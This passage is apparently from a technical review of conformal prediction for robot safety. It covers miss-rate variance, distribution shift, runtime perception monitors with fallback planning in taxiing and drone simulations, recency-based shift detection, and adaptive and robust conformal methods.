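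| ε | Reported variance | Standard deviation | Expected if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00096 | 3.1 | 2.7–3.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.0019 | 4.4 | 3.8–4.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.0014 | 3.7 | 4.6–5.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.0023 | 4.8 | 5.3–5.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.0024 | 4.9 | 5.9–6.4 |

At ε = 0.04, the standard deviation is as large as the target, so a split with no misses and one with 8% misses would both be ordinary. Independent misses would produce about this much spread in samples this small, and no row shows more spread than expected, so the authors are right to that extent. However, roughly half of the variance at ε = 0.04 comes from chance variation in the calibration set, so alarms tuned on different splits differ in their true miss rates by about three percentage points. Farid and colleagues describe this effect.

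The experiment could not have detected clustering. Shuffling fixes the spread between splits as well as the average miss rate. For given numbers of unsafe cases, the spread is the same for any pool of data without ties, however the original situations were related. Also, if the prediction model misjudges a lorry ahead, it will probably misjudge the same lorry a second later, but data with only one trajectory per scene contain no such pairs. A test for clustering would have to keep the data from each drive together and count the misses in each drive.

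### A 5% average in the rain

Even with a high-confidence guarantee, an alarm can perform poorly in some situations, because the guarantee covers only the average across them. Suppose one danger in ten occurs in rain. An alarm that misses 1% of dangers in dry weather and 41% in rain has an overall false negative rate of 5%, which meets the target but leaves a driver in a wet climate with a poor alarm. This is plausible because a prediction model trained mostly on dry roads is likely to make its worst errors on wet ones.

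Angelopoulos and Bates report that the ideal guarantee, a limit on the miss rate in every situation given everything the car can observe, is impossible in general. In Sun's statement of the theorem, prediction regions that are valid at almost every point must be infinitely large on average if nothing is assumed about the source of the data. The equivalent for an alarm would be to warn almost all the time. The guarantee is impossible because a detailed observation, such as a camera image, practically never repeats. The calibration data therefore contain no other case exactly like the present one, and the other cases help only if similar situations are assumed to carry similar risks.

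The engineer can get guarantees for a few broad conditions by calibrating separately for each, such as rain and dry weather, just as the Mondrian method separates safe from unsafe cases. But each group then needs at least 20 dangers of its own for a 5% target. A set of 30 dangers would contain about three from rainy weather, so the alarm would have to sound constantly whenever it rained. Collecting 20 rainy dangers would take about 200 dangers in all. Also separating day from night and motorways from other roads would create eight groups, which would require at least 160 dangers even if they fell evenly among the groups.

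Luo and colleagues give the example of a driver assistance system with a 95% guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining. Their method does not provide this kind of guarantee. They leave it to future work, and add that any method that does would have to be sample-efficient to be useful in robotics.

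## Aircraft and robots whose conditions change

Even separate guarantees for wet and dry roads would cover only conditions that the engineer sampled in advance. Robots also face distribution shift, which means that the mix of situations they encounter changes after calibration, for example because winter arrives, a camera ages, or a company sends its cars to a new city. Whether the bound on missed dangers still holds depends on what has changed.

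### More danger, or danger that looks different

The bound still holds if only the frequency of danger changes. The test that deleted safe examples from the nuScenes data was certain to show this, because the algorithm discards those examples in its first step, so deleting them beforehand cannot change its warnings.

However, a smaller share of warnings is justified when dangers are rarer. In the earlier example, with 20 dangers in 1,000 situations, the alarm gave 19 justified warnings and 49 needless ones. With 2 dangers and the same error rates, it would give about 2 justified warnings and 50 needless ones, and drivers might start to ignore it.

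The bound fails if the model's predictions for dangerous situations change. Suppose the alarm stays silent when the predicted distance is above 14 metres, and the model predicted more than that in 3% of past dangerous situations. On snow, cars slide further than the model predicts, and the share rises to 20%. The alarm then misses 20% of dangerous situations, and the old calibration data don't show the increase.

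*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* proposes collecting a new calibration set after the shift. The paper considers this feasible because most of its experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. But if one situation in fifty is unsafe, as in the Lyft data, collecting 50 unsafe examples takes about 2,500 situations. A 5% target requires at least 20 unsafe examples, which still takes about 1,000 situations. Until then, the car has either an alarm without a valid guarantee or one that always sounds. Engineers must also notice the change, and the new conditions must last long enough for the new data to be useful.

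### A fallback plan for when the camera fails

A neural network trained on clear mornings may misjudge an aircraft's position on the runway when it rains. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, accept that such a network will sometimes fail and design the rest of the system to account for those failures. They assume engineers can make some trial runs in the new conditions before deployment, for example when an aircraft whose network was trained on American runways moves to Europe.

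Their runtime monitor watches the network during operation, using an anomaly score that is meant to be high when the camera images look unfamiliar. A perception fault occurs when the error in the network's estimate exceeds a tolerance the engineer sets. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback plan that uses only its sensors other than the camera.

The central paper's guarantee covers one situation at a time, but a monitor makes many checks in a single run. If each run contained 20 dangerous moments, each with an independent 5% chance of a miss, 64% of runs would have at least one miss. This calculation would not give the true figure, because consecutive images are nearly identical and so the moments are not independent.

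Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on a single moment in each run. If the alarm sounds at or before the first perception fault, the robot is already following its fallback plan and no longer uses the faulty estimates. So they record the anomaly score at the first fault of each calibration run that has one. These scores are independent because the runs are, even though the images within a run are not. The monitor ranks the current score among them with the central paper's algorithm, in reverse order because a high score now signals danger. It sounds the alarm unless the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded ones. As in the method of Feldman and colleagues, earlier checks can only add warnings.

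The fallback must also be safe. A drone that simply lands when its vision fails may come down on a busy road. The system uses model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several moves ahead, makes the first one and then plans again. At each step it computes two plans:

- The normal plan pursues the task.
- The fallback plan leads to a recovery set, a region where the robot can stay safe without its camera, such as the ground in an empty field. It has to work for any disturbance within known limits and any camera error within the tolerance.

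Both plans must start with the same move, so that if the alarm sounds at the next step, the robot can switch to the rest of the fallback plan. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the controller can find such a pair of plans at the start, it can find one at every later step until the alarm, as long as the camera error stays within the tolerance.

They illustrate this with a simulated drone that has to cross a road. The drone first keeps a landing spot on the near side within reach, slows down, and crosses once it has a feasible plan to land on the far side. With a simpler controller, which looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone crash-landed on the road. The simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the monitor itself.

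If |A| calibration runs contained a fault, the chance that the monitor misses the first fault of a new run is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \text{TV},$$

where δ is the risk level chosen by the engineer, and TV is the total variation distance between first faults in calibration and in deployment. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The event that matters here is a first-fault score low enough for the monitor to stay silent. If its probability was 5% in calibration, it can be at most 5% plus the distance in deployment.

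With 49 faults and δ = 3%, the first two terms add up to 5%. A total variation distance of 0.15 raises the bound to 20%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) derives the same additive penalty for a different use of conformal prediction, and shows that the penalty also applies to a high-confidence guarantee.

The last term is zero if the mix of environments is the same in calibration and deployment, and if engineers collect the calibration runs with the same controller, using the robot's true position to trigger the fallback at the first fault. A deployed run then unfolds as a calibration run would until a fault or an alarm occurs. If either condition fails, the distance is unknown, and Sinha and colleagues note that it cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. The guarantee therefore allows any difference between the network's training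 data and the new conditions, as long as the calibration runs come from those conditions.

### Taxiing in rain and snow

Sinha and colleagues tested the alarm in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft had to taxi down a runway without straying more than 6 metres from the centre line. Its network was trained on 40,000 labelled images, all taken on clear mornings. Each run began in clear weather, but visibility could worsen at a random time. The anomaly score came from a second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images, that tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. An error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading counted as a fault, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

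The researchers calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every risk level, and false alarms were close to zero even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. The rest stopped unnecessarily. False alarms were still rare because the researchers count an alarm as false only if no perception fault ever occurs, and some faults would have done no harm.

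As in the driving tests, calibration and test cases came from the same source, so the low false alarm rate is the more informative finding. Sinha and colleagues also point out that calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network. They are comparing 100 whole runs, each with many images, to 40,000 single images, but 100 runs is still a modest number to collect in a simulator. On a real runway, engineers would need to measure the aircraft's true position independently and let the camera system fail repeatedly.

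### Guessing which image is newer

Engineers must detect a change before they can recalibrate for it. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, detect gradual change by training a network to predict which of two images is more recent. After each episode, such as one trip down the runway, they pair a random image from it with one from an earlier episode kept out of training. The network receives the pair in random order and can predict better than chance only if something about the images has changed.

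If nothing has changed, the new image and the held-back one were just as likely to have arrived in each other's place, given everything that happened before. Whichever image the network picks, it is right in one arrangement and wrong in the other. Each guess therefore has a 50% chance of being right given the past, however well the network was trained, as long as the held-back image has not been used before.

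A running score starts at 1 and records how the guesses go. After n guesses, of which S were right, it is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S}}{\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e\right)^{n}}.$$

A right guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so without a shift the score is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given all values so far, equals the current one. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is the standard example. If a gambler who starts with 1 euro and stops at 100 euros got there more than 1% of the time, the expected fortune would be above 1 euro and the game would not be fair. Similarly, by Doob's inequality, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if there is no shift. Luo and colleagues raise the alarm at that level. Thirteen right guesses in a row are enough to trigger it, since 1.46¹³ is about 140, while twelve give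 about 95.

The condition "given the past" is essential. The paper's proof assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable and that each is right half the time, which is not enough. If one coin flip decided whether all the guesses were right or all were wrong, both assumptions would hold, yet the score would pass 100 in half of all runs. Using a fresh held-back image for every guess rules this out.

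After each guess, the researchers add the new image to the training data and update the network, which takes under two seconds on a laptop. This lets the network learn to recognise changes it had never encountered.

### From afternoon to night

The main test used 1,000 simulated taxiing episodes spread over a day. The network trained on the episodes from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. and then received the evening episodes in order. Luo and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Vovk and others, which builds a martingale from conformal prediction, and with a version of Vovk's method that uses image features from a pre-trained network. The table shows averages over 100 trials.

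| Method | Evening episodes before the alarm | Time of the alarm | Trials with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 5:12 p.m. | 0 |
| Conformal martingale | 161.18 | 7:25 p.m. | 34 |
| Conformal martingale with learned features | 37.44 | 5:30 p.m. | 1 |

An aircraft steering by camera consistently failed after about 6:20 p.m., and recency prediction gave more than an hour's notice. The paper describes it as up to 11 times faster than prior work. It was about 2.6 times faster than the version with learned features.

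An average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network was almost always correct from the first evening images. Its training episodes ran from morning into afternoon, so it may have already learned how images change as the day goes on. When the simulated camera was suddenly knocked askew in another test, the alarm took an average of 21.8 episodes to go off. On a standard collection of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, it took 69 images on average, but 313 for JPEG compression, which barely alters such pictures.

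Luo and colleagues also made 300 runs without a shift, each with 200 new episodes. Two of the runs (0.67%) produced a false alarm, in line with the 1% limit.

The researchers then tested the method on a free-flyer, a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and imitates a spacecraft docking. After each episode, they stuck another white strip over the visual target. The method raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot failed to reach its target at episode 30. Neither of the other methods gave a warning before the failure. The demonstration is realistic but covers only one sequence of episodes.

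The 1% limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed shifts. According to the paper, no useful test can guarantee how soon it will detect a shift, because shifts can be arbitrarily small. The score's formula implies that, in the long run, the score grows only if the network guesses right more than 62% of the time. At 70% accuracy, the alarm takes roughly 58 episodes to go off. At 60%, the score tends to shrink, so the alarm may never go off.

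The method suits changes that build up over many episodes. One strange image is not evidence that the source has changed, and images from the same episode are too similar to count as separate evidence. A large fleet can respond faster because each robot supplies its own episodes. The alarm does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so engineers still have to find out whether performance is at risk before they recalibrate or retrain.

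### Single surprises

A self-driving car may misinterpret a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights and never encounter another. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), also from Pavone's group, presents a two-stage method for handling such events. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings of the robot's ordinary experiences. If none is similar, a slower language model assesses whether the scene is dangerous and which fallback to use. The controller keeps several fallback plans available while the language model runs.

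In 500 simulated drone scenarios, this system always reached the landing area that the language model chose. The 2023 fallback controller, which does not account for the model's reasoning time, did so in 23%. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene, compared with 0.03 seconds for a small embedding model. In simulated driving, the best embedding detector caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, although it was given a perfect list of the objects in view.

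The paper proves only that the robot can reach the chosen fallback in time if the language model responds within a set limit. It does not prove that the system will detect the anomaly or that the model will choose a good fallback. The detector's threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary experience, and Sinha and colleagues leave conformal guarantees to future work. Calibrating on ordinary experience could limit only false alarms, as with the monitor for two-armed robots.

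### Adapting to errors or allowing for them

Adaptive conformal inference drops exchangeability and corrects the threshold as errors occur. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use it to decide when a robot should hand control to a backup controller. At each step t, the working error rate αₜ sets the margin of caution, and the system then updates it by

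$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where α is the target and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and λ = 0.01, an error lowers the working rate by 0.0095 and a correct step raises it by 0.0005. The working rate can't drift far, because the system becomes cautious enough to rule out errors when it gets too low. Over time the rises and falls must therefore balance, at one error for every 19 correct steps.

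This works for any sequence of events, but only as a long-run average. If the working rate starts at the target, the gap between the actual and target error rates is at most 96/T after T steps. The bound therefore takes 9,600 steps to guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point, and errors may cluster along the way. The method also requires feedback after each step on whether it was wrong. In the system of Huriot and colleagues, this feedback comes from a learned safety value, so the bound applies to errors in predicting that value, not to actual collisions. They call this "a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard safety guarantee". In two simulated settings, their system led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold.

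In *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) apply the same update rule to robots that learn by trial and error. They state their safety constraint as a probability at each step, but a guarantee about the long-run average is too weak to support that.

Robust conformal prediction instead allows for a shift in advance. The engineer chooses a maximum distance between the calibration and deployment data distributions, and the method adds enough margin to cover every shift within it. For the warning system, allowing for a total variation distance of 0.03 at a 5% target requires calibrating to 2%, which takes at least 50 unsafe examples instead of 20. If the allowed distance is 0.05 or more, the alarm has to sound all the time.

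Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the allowance small. Their planner observes a condition such as traffic density, and a generative model produces matching synthetic calibration data. The margin then needs to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and reality. The method bounds the chance of a prediction error anywhere in a run, which a time average cannot do. The bound holds only if the observed condition captures what has changed and the remaining difference is within the chosen distance. In simulations with moving obstacles, the planner had fewer safety violations than one calibrated once on fixed data.
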